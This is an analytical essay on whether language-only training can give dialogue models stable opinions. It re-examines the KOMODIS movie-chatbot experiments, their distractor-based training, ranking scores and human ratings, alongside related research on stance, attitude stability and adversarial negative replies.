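# Can training on text alone give a dialogue model stable attitudes?

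## Attitudes, sentiment and what a text-trained model is asked to learn

A dialogue model is a program that takes a conversation as input and produces the next reply. Since the late 2010s, most dialogue models have been language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They write fluently and answer questions of taste as readily as questions of fact, but it is less clear whether their answers about taste reflect lasting attitudes. A model may praise a film in one reply and criticize it two replies later, and each reply can make sense on its own.

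Galetzka, Eneh and Schlangen (2020) encountered this problem with a movie chatbot in *A Corpus of Controlled Opinionated and Knowledgeable Movie Discussions for Training Neural Conversation Models*. They suggested that training on text may have taught the model which replies fit a conversation, but not how to tell one opinion from another.

### Predicting the next token

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Training adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers inside the network, so as to make the prediction loss small:

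L = Σᵢ −log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i in the text, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use (512 in the movie chatbot). Suppose the text reads "I love Pulp Fiction" and the model gives "love" a probability of 1/5 after "I". The loss for that token is about 1.6. At a probability of 1/50 it would be about 3.9, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The right answer at every position is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The formula has no term for who is speaking or what that person thinks, so this information enters only where the earlier tokens reveal it.

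Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 12 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Galetzka (2022), in *Investigating and Improving Background Context Consistency in Neural Conversation Models*, treats low perplexity as a sign of fluency. The dissertation reports that on PersonaChat, a collection of chats between crowd workers playing assigned personalities, a model from the GPT family reached 16.28, compared with 29.01 for older recurrent networks.

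Perplexity is a poor guide to opinion. In a reply of fourteen tokens, about the average length in the movie chats, a single token can decide between praise and blame. Suppose two models differ only at that token, where one is certain of the right word and the other splits its probability evenly between the right word and its opposite. The second model's perplexity on that reply is higher by a factor of 2^(1/14), or about 5 per cent, which would raise a perplexity of 12 to 12.6. In conversation, though, the second model would be equally likely to say that it likes the film or that it dislikes it.

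Training normally has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of running text. The first GPT learned from 7,000 unpublished books, and GPT-2 from about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Pretraining is language-only if the sole task is to predict the next token and the text carries no labels for opinions or speakers. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller collection closer to the intended use, here dialogues. As Galetzka describes it, a dialogue of n utterances yields n − 1 training examples, since every utterance after the first serves once as the reply to predict. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the reply count towards it.

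Fine-tuning can add a second task, next-utterance classification. The model receives the conversation so far with several candidate replies, one of which really came next. The others are distractors, wrong replies that it must learn to reject. Each candidate passes through the network attached to the conversation, and a small classification layer takes the network's internal state at the end of each one and converts these states into a probability for every candidate. The loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability of the true choice y among n candidates:

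L_clf = −log P(y | x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾; θ)

With four candidates, a blind guess gives the true reply a probability of 1/4, for a loss of about 1.4. How much a model can learn from the task depends heavily on the distractors. Galetzka gives the example of the question "how are you?", where one candidate answers that the speaker is good and the other is about where a film was shot. The topic alone is enough to choose between them. Some of the dissertation's distractors came from other conversations about the same movie, which makes the choice harder. Another set mentioned the same film or person as the true reply but expressed the opposite opinion, so the topic doesn't help at all.

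### Three replies to one question

If someone who likes *Pulp Fiction* is asked what they think of it, they might say "I love it", "I can't stand it" or "It rains in Berlin". Only the first reply is right. The second answers the question but misstates the speaker's attitude, and the third is irrelevant.

"It rains in Berlin" is semantically wrong as a reply to a question about a film, because it is about the weather. Semantic content is the subject of an utterance and what is said about it, leaving aside any approval or disapproval. One can therefore reject the reply without knowing anything about the speaker.

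"I can't stand it" is the right kind of answer to the question, since it gives a verdict on the film. Plenty of people could say it truthfully, but it is wrong for this speaker, and noticing that requires knowing what this speaker thinks. This is a wrong-sentiment reply. In a large body of text, the weather remark will seldom follow the question, while both verdicts will follow it often, from different people.

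The name "wrong-sentiment" is convenient but slightly imprecise. In language technology, sentiment means the positive or negative tone of a text, whoever holds it and whatever it is about. Stance is narrower. It is the position an utterance expresses for or against a named target. "I can't stand people who run down *Pulp Fiction*" is negative in sentiment, but its stance towards the film is favourable. Galetzka and colleagues met a related problem when labelling opinions automatically. Their software rated the sentence "I enjoy Pulp Fiction, but Bruce Willis performed poorly" as negative, and so recorded a negative opinion of the film. When they split the sentence in two, the software rated the opinion of the film as positive and that of the actor as negative.

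A tweet's stance towards a subject can differ from its sentiment, meaning whether its language is positive or negative. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) collected 4,163 tweets on five subjects, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the proposition that climate change is a real concern. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance. Some months later, at least five people judged its sentiment without being shown the subject. Of the 169 climate tweets in the test set, 72.8% were in favour of the proposition, yet 51.48% used negative language. Even if every tweet that was not in favour was negative, at least 41 of the 123 in favour, or a third, were negative too. This is unsurprising, since people who think climate change is serious tend to sound alarmed.

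Mohammad and colleagues then tested how well perfect knowledge of sentiment could predict stance. They took the human sentiment labels and, for each subject, matched them to "favour" and "against" in whichever way worked best. This gave an F-score of 57.2 when all subjects were pooled. The F-score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Guessing each subject's most common stance scored higher on the pooled measure, at 65.2, but sentiment did better when the researchers averaged the scores by subject, at 53.1 against 40.1. Many of the errors came from tweets that gave an opinion about something other than the subject. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is positive in sentiment but counts against Donald Trump. Sentiment scored only 33.3 on such tweets, compared with 65.3 on tweets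 that gave an opinion about the subject itself.

Sentiment is probably a better guide to stance in conversations about films than in political tweets, because people who chat about a film mostly say what they think of it. But a model could master tone and still get stances wrong, so evidence that a model represents sentiment is at best partial evidence that it represents stance.

### From a stance to a stable attitude

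An attitude belongs to a speaker and lasts, whereas a stance belongs to an utterance. Erber, Hodges and Wilson point out that most definitions of attitude in social psychology include persistence, and they quote Petty and Cacioppo's 1981 definition: "an enduring positive or negative feeling about some person, object, or issue". A guest who says "I love it" out of politeness has expressed a favourable stance without having the attitude. Similarly, a single reply from a dialogue model shows a stance but doesn't show that the model has the corresponding attitude.

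Psychologists study the stability of attitudes as part of what they call attitude strength. In *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, Miller and Peterson (2004) use Krosnick and Petty's definition, which says that an attitude is strong to the extent that it persists, resists change, affects how a person processes information and guides behaviour. This definition applies fairly directly to conversation. A speaker with a stable liking for *Pulp Fiction* gives compatible answers to "Is it any good?" and "Isn't it overrated?", still likes the film ten turns later, and keeps that view when the other person merely insists that the film is rubbish. The liking also shapes related answers, such as whether to recommend the film to a friend or where to rank it among the director's other work.

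A change of role needs more careful interpretation, because someone who loves the film can convincingly play a character who hates it. The attitude has survived if it returns after the performance and also persists in roles that give no reason to drop it, such as a teacher or a travel agent.

A stable attitude can still change. Galetzka and colleagues ask only that a speaker not switch opinion without some overt trigger in the conversation, and a good argument is presumably such a trigger. They illustrate unprompted switching with an invented dialogue in which the system says it loves *Pulp Fiction*, the user agrees, and the system then says it hates the movie. When the user expresses surprise, the system says it does not know the film and asks whether it is good. Each line is a passable answer to the one before it. The researchers attribute such behaviour partly to training data, such as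 Twitter exchanges and film subtitles, that mix many speakers without recording who they are or what they think.

Miller and Peterson report that people's own ratings of attitude strength are virtually uncorrelated with indirect measures, such as how quickly they answer, and that the two kinds of measure predict different things. A speaker who passes one test of stability may well fail another, so asking a dialogue model how firmly it holds a view cannot replace trying to change that view.

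People do not always have stable attitudes either. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected by chance. If everyone either had a fixed view or tossed a coin, this would mean that just 30% had fixed views, while the other 70% tossed a coin and half of them matched by luck. Answers that do not reflect a settled evaluation came to be known as non-attitudes. *Attitudes over Time* (Brown and Albarracín, 2005) describes a continuum from non-attitudes to objects that people strongly associate with an evaluation.

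Later researchers have disagreed about what the instability means. Some argued that people had real views but vague survey questions measured them badly. Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019) by combining several questions into one scale, which reduces random error. They studied 475 Americans who answered the same survey in 1972 and 1976, and checked whether these people knew which presidential candidate stood where on four economic issues. Even with the combined scale, the correlation between earlier and later scores was only 0.36 among people who got none of the four right, compared with 0.88 among those who got all four right (1 would be perfect agreement). From several such surveys, they conclude that the instability lies mainly in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many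 policy issues. Hill and Kriesi (2001) accept that one group has unstable opinions but dispute that its members answer more or less at random.

The practical lesson for dialogue models is to ask each question more than once and in different wordings. If the answer changes, the wording might be the cause, and a model may give a fluent answer, even repeating it more often than chance would predict, without holding a settled view. A stable attitude is much easier to hold about a film one has seen than about federal housing policy. Converse found that stability declined as the questions moved further from things people knew.

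### Supplied attitudes and trained-in attitudes

A model can say "I love it" because the attitude is in its input or because it learned the attitude in training. In the movie experiment, the input for each conversation included a profile, which might contain the sentence "I like Pulp Fiction", and the model had to answer accordingly. Galetzka writes the context of a reply as C = (D, K), where D is the dialogue so far and K is private information that includes the speaker's opinions. A reply is consistent if it agrees with everything in K about the speaker. If K is empty, any attitude has to come from the weights θ learned in training.

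Whether a change of opinion counts as success or failure depends on whether the model was given a profile. If the profile is changed to "I don't like Pulp Fiction", a model that uses it properly should switch to "I can't stand it". If there is no profile, a switch between two askings suggests that the model had no stable attitude. A chatbot that contradicts its profile has failed to use part of its input, which is only weak evidence about whether training could fix an opinion in its weights. Perfect obedience to profiles also doesn't show that the model would hold any attitude without one. Today's assistants can have a leaning from training and an assigned position at the same time, for instance when they are instructed to argue against the view they lean towards.

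A bias learned in training need not be an attitude, either. In Galetzka's fine-tuned movie models, the word "not" kept a high probability in answers to "Do you like Bruce Willis?" whether the profile named Willis as a favourite actor or as one the speaker disliked. Some of that is harmless, since a fan may begin "I do not like Samuel L. Jackson, but…". Galetzka mainly attributes it to the models overestimating frequent words such as "not". This bias persists across profiles, but it is not an opinion of Bruce Willis, because it would affect answers about any other actor in the same way.

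## The 2020 movie-chat experiment

Galetzka and colleagues built their chatbot to test a new collection of conversations called KOMODIS, for "Knowledgable and Opinionated MOvie DIScussions". Every speaker had instructions about what to think, so one can check what they said against their assigned opinions.

### Conversations with assigned opinions

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them for chats of about three minutes, each on one of 500 films. Each person saw a private profile with a few facts and opinions. The facts came from the film database IMDb and included plot summaries, release dates and trivia about the actors. For each film, person or genre in the facts, a program picked an opinion on a scale from "favourite" to "strong dislike", or "unknown", and wrote it as a sentence, such as "I don't like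 Bruce Willis".

The program picked these opinions at random, which makes the data well suited to testing whether a model uses its profile. A model may have learned from its training text that most people admire *Pulp Fiction*, but that doesn't help if the profile was just as likely to contain a dislike. To get the opinion right, the model has to use the profile or what the speaker has already said. The researchers also kept each film in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test conversations are about films that were not in the fine-tuning data.

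Some pairs of speakers had identical profiles, some had different but compatible ones, and some had clashing opinions. In one conversation about *Raging Bull*, the first speaker was supposed to like the film and the second to dislike it, but both were supposed to admire Jake LaMotta, whom the profiles list as its writer. The second speaker expressed both opinions in one sentence: "I think he's a great writer, but I just didn't like the movie".

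In early trials, people copied out their trivia and rushed through the task, so the researchers raised the pay, added a bonus for longer chats and limited each person to five chats a day. They discarded 1,032 of the first 8,000 conversations, mostly because one partner had stopped answering, and a second round brought the total to 7,519. These contain about 103,500 utterances by 569 people.

The researchers read 50 randomly chosen conversations to see whether people had stuck to their assigned opinions. They found 377 mentions of films, people and other items from the profiles. Of these, 270 expressed the assigned opinion, 8 contradicted it and 99 expressed no opinion. The reported accuracy of 97% (270 of 278) leaves out the neutral mentions. Galetzka argues that an error rate of about 3% should not stop a model from learning to express opinions, which seems reasonable. If the chatbot often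 contradicts its profile, careless speakers in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason.

### The model and its profile

The chatbot was a 12-layer GPT. The researchers pretrained it on a corpus of books with over a billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on KOMODIS. They followed a method that Wolf and colleagues had used successfully on PersonaChat in *TransferTransfo* (2019). The model receives one long sequence containing the facts and opinions from the profile, then the conversation so far, and finally the reply.

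Each token enters the network as the sum of three lists of numbers, which represent the token itself, its position, and the kind of text it belongs to, such as a fact, an opinion, or an utterance by one of the two speakers. All the facts and opinions share the same position numbers, so the model cannot attach meaning to their order. Apart from the third list, nothing marks the opinions as special, so the model has to learn from the fine-tuning examples that a sentence such as "I don't like Bruce Willis" in the profile should govern what it says about him.

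Fine-tuning combined next-token prediction with next-utterance classification among four candidates. After training, the chatbot wrote each reply with beam search, a method that builds several drafts token by token and keeps the most probable ones, here four. It then added the classification layer's score to each finished draft and chose the draft with the highest total.

Better training on distractors can therefore improve the chatbot's replies either by changing what the network writes or by improving only the choice among drafts. If all four drafts praise the film, however, the classification layer cannot produce the criticism that the profile calls for, however well it chooses.

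### Finding replies with the opposite opinion

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot with random distractors and another with distractors that expressed the opposite opinion of the same film or person. To find the opposing distractors, they needed to know which opinion each utterance expressed, and labelling every utterance by hand would have taken a lot of work.

Galetzka describes how a program produced the labels with CoreNLP, a general toolkit for analysing English. The program first replaced pronouns with the names they referred to, so "I like it!" became "I like Pulp Fiction!". CoreNLP handled long titles and unusual names poorly, so the program temporarily replaced every film title with "Pulp Fiction" and people's names with simple ones such as "Steve". It then split sentences into clauses, ideally with one named item in each, to separate opinions of the film from opinions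 of its actors. Finally, CoreNLP rated each clause on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

The software's ratings matched the speakers' profiles in 80.1% of cases. Since speakers had nearly always followed their profiles, most of the mismatches were presumably the software's mistakes. Galetzka considered the ratings too inaccurate for training and kept only those that matched the profile. These should be fairly reliable, but they probably favour bluntly worded opinions, because software recognizes "I love it" more easily than irony or faint praise. The software also rated 53% of mentions as neutral, compared with 26% (99 of 377) in the 50 conversations that people read, so it seems to have missed many opinions.

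If the true reply had a label, the program looked for an utterance with the opposite opinion about the same item to use as one distractor. The other two were random replies from conversations about the same film. If the true reply had no label, all three distractors were random. The 2020 paper calls these "rule-based distractors", but "sentiment-based" is more descriptive.

Most training examples probably contained no opposite opinion. The conversations contain 54,311 mentions of named items, according to the dissertation. If 47% of these were not neutral and the program kept four fifths of their labels, there were about 20,000 usable labels for 103,500 utterances. By this rough estimate, only about one reply in five had a distractor expressing the opposite opinion. The share could be somewhat higher if the count leaves out pronouns.

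The paper and the dissertation differ on two details of the setup. The paper says that the random distractors came from other conversations about the same film and that placeholders such as "movie#0" replaced all the names. The dissertation lists the same results under original names, says the random distractors came from anywhere in the collection, and treats same-film distractors as a separate type. The dissertation's account is probably right because it is later and reports each variant separately, so the rest of this analysis relies on it.

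### What the ranking scores measured

To compare the two versions, Galetzka and colleagues used a score called hits@1. As *TransferTransfo* defines it, the model sees the true next reply among 19 random replies from other conversations, and the score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks the true one first. Guessing would give 5%. Galetzka's dissertation reports the following results for GPT, where "symbols" means that the input contained a code for each opinion instead of a sentence:

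| Names in the text | Opinions in the input | Distractors in training | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sentences | Random | 12.38 | 74.22 |
| Original | Sentences | Sentiment-based | 13.50 | 79.33 |
| Placeholders | Sentences | Random | 12.77 | 63.40 |
| Placeholders | Sentences | Sentiment-based | 13.94 | 65.89 |
| Placeholders | Symbols | Random | 12.94 | 64.44 |
| Placeholders | Symbols | Sentiment-based | 14.65 | 66.27 |

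The first two rows appear in the 2020 paper. Sentiment-based distractors raised hits@1 by about 5 points, and the researchers concluded that their opinion labels were useful. However, perplexity worsened from 12.38 to 13.50, which means that the model typically gave a true reply of 14 tokens less than a third of the probability it had before. Galetzka suggests that the harder classification task may have interfered with learning to predict text, and that choosing better among drafts could make up for this in conversation.

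The gain in hits@1 is weak evidence that the model learned to tell opinions apart, because the test hardly required it. All 19 wrong replies were random for both versions of the chatbot, so if the true reply was "I love Pulp Fiction", the model could usually find it by rejecting replies about other films. A proper test would have paired the true reply with an equally suitable one expressing the opposite opinion, and checked whether the model's choice changed with the profile. Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports such a test for these models.

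Other researchers had already found that models can do well at ranking replies by matching words. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) describes a chatbot competition based on PersonaChat. The organizers added a copy of the other speaker's last message to the candidate replies. Most models did worse, even though people rarely repeat what they have just been told and the extra candidate should have made little difference. The organizers concluded that the models probably relied too much on words shared with the last message. They also tested the models on profiles rewritten in different words. One older baseline model's score dropped sharply, while the entry from Hugging Face, the company where the *TransferTransfo* recipe originated, did best. That recipe, which was used for the movie chatbot, may therefore depend less on exact wording than some others, but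 this doesn't show that it distinguishes liking from disliking.

Names helped the movie chatbot. With random distractors and opinions written as sentences, replacing the names with placeholders lowered hits@1 from 74.22% to 63.40%. It also cut the gain from sentiment-based distractors to 2.5 points, or 1.8 points when symbols represented the opinions. If that gain came from recognizing opinions, the placeholders should have increased it. Once every film is called "movie#0", a random reply such as "I love movie#0" fits a conversation about any film, and often only the opinion is wrong, so telling opinions apart should help more.

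It is hard to know how much weight to put on a 2-point gain. The test set contains a tenth of the conversations, or roughly 10,000 utterances. If the researchers used all of them, the choice of test examples would be unlikely to produce a difference of that size, though it easily could if they used only a few hundred. The tables also give only one result per setup, so they do not show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the same model again.

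### The missing comparison

Sentiment-based distractors differ from random ones in more than their opinions. They mention the same item as the true reply, and the replies that accompany them come from conversations about the same film. Either difference could help the model learn more from the classification task, even if it made no use of the opinions. To isolate the effect of the opinions, one would train the same GPT on the same candidate sets but replace each opposite-opinion distractor with a reply that mentions the same item and expresses any opinion or none; Galetzka reports no such run.

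The closest substitute is a later series of experiments with GPT-2, in which some models learned from random distractors and others from same-film distractors. Galetzka tested each model twice, once with random wrong replies and once with wrong replies from conversations about the same film. These are the results with opinions written as sentences:

| Names in the text | Distractors in training | Hits@1, random candidates (%) | Hits@1, same-film candidates (%) |
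|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 79.01 | 37.40 |
| Original | Same film | 74.05 | 66.41 |
| Placeholders | Random | 69.85 | 48.85 |
| Placeholders | Same film | 66.69 | 66.41 |

The model in the first row found the true reply 79% of the time among random candidates, but only 37% of the time when all the candidates were about the same film. Much of its apparent skill must have come from recognizing the film. The model in the third row supports this interpretation. It trained with placeholders, so it could not rely on names, and it did worse with random candidates but better with same-film ones. Training on same-film distractors raised the same-film score to 66%, with or without names.

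Some of the apparent errors on the hard test may not be errors. Galetzka points out that a reply from another conversation about the same film can happen to be a good continuation. Even so, the improvement from 37% to 66% shows that the model could learn to use finer clues when the easy ones no longer worked. Those clues need not have been opinions, since same-film candidates also differ in whether they answer a question about the plot, mention the right actor or say goodbye at the right moment.

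The GPT-2 test seems to have been small. Nearly all of its percentages match, to two decimal places, what 262 examples would give. For instance, 207 out of 262 is 79.01%, and 98 out of 262 is 37.40%. If the test did use 262 examples, the drop from 79% to 74% on random candidates amounts to 13 replies and could be due to chance. The rise from 37% to 66% amounts to 76 replies, which is far too many to be due to chance.

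On random candidates, same-film distractors lowered GPT-2's score, while sentiment-based distractors raised GPT's. The opposite opinions may have helped, but the models also differed, and the sentiment-based training still included many random distractors because most replies had no label. Galetzka concludes from the GPT-2 results that training should always include some random distractors. The sentiment-based runs may have done well just because they mixed easy and hard examples.

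### What the human ratings show

Galetzka and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers judge the chatbots. The workers chatted about a film without being told that their partner was a program, then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The personality statement was that the conversation fitted the character described in the profile, and the consistency statement was that the conversation was consistent overall. Other workers read conversations from KOMODIS and rated the human speakers. The researchers included questions with known answers, such as the name of the film, to catch people who answered at random.

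The paper says that sentiment-based distractors led to "significantly better results in personality and knowledgeability". It does not say which statistical test the researchers used, but the reported averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. There were 240 conversations with the two chatbots, so suppose each had 120. If m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations and n the number of conversations per chatbot, then

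t = (m₂ − m₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

The statistic t is the difference between the averages divided by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance. For personality, the averages are 3.86 and 4.01 and the standard deviations are 0.65 and 0.69, so t = 0.15 / 0.087, or about 1.7. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if t is at least about 2. The last column of the table gives t for all five statements.

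| Statement | Human speakers | Random distractors | Sentiment-based distractors | t (between chatbots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 4.20 | 4.01 | 4.11 | 1.0 |
| Attentiveness | 4.22 | 3.90 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Consistency | 4.36 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 0.2 |
| Personality | 4.55 | 3.86 | 4.01 | 1.7 |
| Knowledgeability | 4.14 | 3.93 | 4.04 | 1.3 |

None of the differences reaches 2. The personality difference would just pass a more lenient test for improvement only, but the knowledgeability difference would fail even that. With the same averages and spreads, reaching the usual standard would have required about 155 conversations per chatbot for personality and nearly 300 for knowledgeability.

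The calculation treats every conversation as independent, although only 95 people supplied all 360 ratings, including those of the human conversations. The true uncertainty could be larger if some people generally gave higher ratings than others, or smaller if the same people rated both chatbots and the researchers compared each person's ratings directly. The chatbot with sentiment-based distractors scored higher on all five statements, so it may well have been slightly better, but the ratings do not establish that it kept to its assigned opinions better.

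The gap between the chatbots and the human speakers is clearer. Even the better chatbot scored 0.54 points lower than the human speakers on personality, meaning how well it played its assigned character, and 0.31 lower on consistency. It trailed by no more than 0.13 on the other three statements, which included sounding natural and answering questions. Sentiment-based distractors closed only about a fifth of the personality gap. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people judged the human speakers by reading finished conversations and the chatbots by talking to them.

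The consistency rating barely changed, and it is an imprecise measure of stable opinions. A chatbot can be consistent while expressing the wrong opinion, for example by always praising a film its profile says it dislikes. Other failures may not look like contradictions. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with random distractors said that it didn't really like the horror film *Saw*, then gave the same answer when the user changed the subject to reading books. It had kept its opinion of the film but didn't follow the change of subject. Galetzka also found that the models' reasons for their opinions often seemed arbitrary. One model called an actor great and then mentioned that he had once played for a local soccer team.

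### Counting contradictions

The 2020 paper gives no figure for how often the chatbots contradicted their profiles. The researchers report only that they sometimes noticed inconsistent opinions when they talked to both versions. Galetzka's dissertation describes a later study that counted contradictions in seven GPT-2 models trained on KOMODIS with different ways of encoding the profile. Four colleagues held 20 conversations with each model. Twenty other people then marked every reply that agreed with or contradicted a fact or opinion in the profile.

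Among replies marked as either agreeing with or contradicting the profile's opinions, between 33% and 71% agreed, depending on the model. For facts, the range was 56% to 74%, and six of the seven models did better on facts than on opinions. The model whose input was most like that of the 2020 chatbot scored 74% on facts and 50% on opinions, which is about what a model would score on opinions if it ignored its profile and chose between praise and criticism at random. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few conversations, and they describe different models from those of 2020. But they suggest that contradictions could be common in this kind of chatbot, even when its consistency ratings were respectable.

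In another study in the dissertation, people marked 80 to 90% of the chatbots' opinions as correct, which seems to show the opposite. However, they marked only 71% of the human speakers' opinions as correct, compared with 97% in the earlier check of KOMODIS. Galetzka left these results out of the analysis after finding that the raters had also judged opinions on matters the profiles did not cover.

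The 2020 experiment could not test the suggestion that language-only pretraining caused the opinion errors, because both chatbots started from the same pretrained GPT and differed only in their distractors. The later ranking experiments used GPT-2, which was pretrained on different text, but they did not measure whether the models expressed the right opinions.

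## The argument, premise by premise

Galetzka and colleagues suggest that their chatbots expressed inconsistent opinions because in pretraining "the model has learned to condition only on language". They reason that "it is much more likely that these utterances were semantically wrong" than that they merely expressed the wrong sentiment, so the model cannot properly learn to distinguish attitudes. They offer this tentatively ("One reason could be"), and no experiment in the paper tests it. It is also unclear which utterances they meant, which affects what counts as evidence for the explanation.

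### Two readings of the remark

They may have meant the mismatches between a model's predictions and the ordinary text it learns from. In a novel, a model might predict a kitchen when the story has moved to a train, or a name where a verb comes next, but it only occasionally predicts praise where the text has blame. Errors about opinion would then be a tiny part of what the model learns from. This reading fits the reference to pretraining, but pretraining contains no wrong utterances, only the text as written and the model's own prediction errors.

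On the distractor reading, "these utterances" are the wrong candidate replies in next-utterance classification. The paper does call them "wrong utterances" when it introduces them. Randomly chosen distractors are nearly always off topic, so a model can reject them without using any information about opinions. But distractors appear only in fine-tuning, and the remark identifies pretraining as the cause. One of the two chatbots was also trained on distractors with the opposite opinion, for perhaps one reply in five, and the researchers noticed inconsistent opinions in both chatbots.

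"Only on language" might also mean language as opposed to the profile. The paper describes an input that uses a special code for each degree of liking, and no book contains such codes. Galetzka's dissertation describes a related problem, "Pre-Training Mismatch": models like GPT learn to continue plain text, which doesn't teach them to use a block of information attached to a conversation. However, according to the dissertation, the two chatbots that people rated received their opinions as full sentences, so their profiles were language too.

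An unfamiliar format doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In the later count of contradictions, the GPT-2 model given full sentences matched its assigned opinions only half the time. The model given three-part records, such as "comedy", "opinion", "I like", matched them 71% of the time, although records look less like ordinary text. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that plain sentences help.

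Both main readings lead to the same argument:

1. The training loss rewards replies that fit the preceding words.
2. Few of the errors that training penalises are wrong only in sentiment.
3. Training therefore gives only a weak signal about sentiment.
4. So the model does not learn to separate attitudes.

The first premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because the preceding words include the profile. If the profile says "I don't like Bruce Willis", a reply that praises him fits those words badly, so a loss that rewards fit will favour criticism. Whether the model learns a stable attitude then depends on how strong that preference is compared with everything else the model has to learn.

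### Which errors does training penalise?

For pretraining, one can work this out from the loss. At each position the network computes a score zⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities pⱼ. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j is the true token, and pⱼ otherwise.

Training raises the score of the true token and lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Galetzka writes that the procedure punishes every wrong token equally, even those that would make sense. That is right in that the loss doesn't depend on whether a wrong token makes sense, but the corrections differ in size. If the true word is "love" and the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.5 and "Berlin" 0.0001, the correction to "hate" is 5,000 times as large as the correction to "Berlin".

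The mix of errors changes as the model improves. At first it spreads its probability widely, and most of what training corrects is nonsense. Once the model has learned that a verdict follows "What do you think of *Pulp Fiction*?", it gives "Berlin" almost no probability but may still give "hate" a lot. The second premise therefore describes early pretraining better than late pretraining. Even then, wrong-sentiment errors are probably a minority late in pretraining, because much of the remaining loss comes from choices that nobody could predict, such as whether a fan writes "love", "enjoy" or "adore".

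Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) directly measured how often random distractors are irrelevant. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* describes their dataset, DailyDialog++, which gives several good and bad replies to each of a set of everyday conversations. They drew the random bad replies from elsewhere in the data, avoiding short ones that might suit any conversation, and the people who checked 500 of them judged 95% irrelevant. A reply that answers the question with the wrong opinion would probably count as relevant, so at most about one random distractor in twenty could have been wrong only in sentiment, and some of those were presumably good replies.

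The movie chatbot's random distractors all came from conversations about films, so more of them may have come close to fitting as replies than in DailyDialog++. But most would have named a different film or answered a different question. So under the distractor reading, the second premise holds for the chatbot with random distractors.

### Rankers that match content

If random distractors teach a model to check little besides topic, the model should have trouble rejecting replies that are on topic but wrong. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) tested this in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, using models that judge whether a reply suits a conversation. Their main model was BERT, which is pretrained to fill in masked words. They trained it to tell good replies from bad ones, and varied the source of the bad ones.

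The data were the 1,142 test conversations of DailyDialog++. Each has five good replies, five random ones and five "adversarial" ones. Crowd workers wrote the adversarial replies to share content with the conversation but still be wrong. In one conversation, a man who has already made five proposals pleads with a woman to marry him. One adversarial reply recommends five tips for a winning project proposal.

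The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%. Every model except the one in the first row trained on five random bad replies per conversation plus five of the type named.

| Bad replies in training | Random test (%) | Adversarial test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 89.34 | 77.82 |
| Good replies altered by simple rules | 88.60 | 77.23 |
| Replies retrieved for shared words | 87.68 | 84.42 |
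| Relevant replies with some words replaced to suit another conversation | 88.32 | 87.45 |
| Adversarial replies written by people | 88.04 | 91.22 |

Models trained with only random bad replies lost more than 11 points of accuracy when the wrong replies shared content with the conversation. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such models rely on content similarity, meaning how closely a reply's subject matter matches the conversation's. They rely on it only partly, since their 78% accuracy is still far above chance.

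*PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. After training on random bad replies, the three models picked the good reply out of six candidates 87 to 89% of the time when the other five were random, but only 66 to 71% when they were adversarial. Training on bad replies that people had written raised the adversarial scores to 95 to 97%. On PersonaChat, adding an earlier utterance from the same conversation to the candidates lowered the score of a model trained on random bad replies from 82% to 32%. Copies of the last message had caused similar errors in the ConvAI2 chatbots.

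These results favour the distractor reading over the pretraining reading. Every row of the BERT table started from the same pretrained network, so pretraining cannot account for the differences between rows. Those differences came from the choice of bad replies, and about 9,000 training conversations with better-chosen bad replies removed most of the weakness. However, all these models were rankers, which learned to accept or reject finished replies and never had to write one, so the results give little evidence about how next-token prediction affects opinions.

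They also say little about sentiment in particular. Gupta and colleagues sorted the ways in which an on-topic reply can be wrong into seven categories:

- wrong people or things
- wrong time expressions
- contradictory or extraneous details
- words that belong to the other speaker
- failure to address what came before
- wrong strategy, which covers the type of speech act, emotion, persona and style
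- poor language

No category isolates wrong-sentiment replies, which would fall partly under contradictions and partly under wrong strategy. The example for contradictions is close to a wrong-sentiment reply. A speaker who regrets having come is asked about the stay and answers, "I enjoyed the concert a lot." That reverses the speaker's attitude, but it also describes a concert instead of the stay. The example for wrong strategy is a cheerful "great work" in reply to someone who can't find the paper clips, which is the wrong tone and doesn't involve a lasting opinion.

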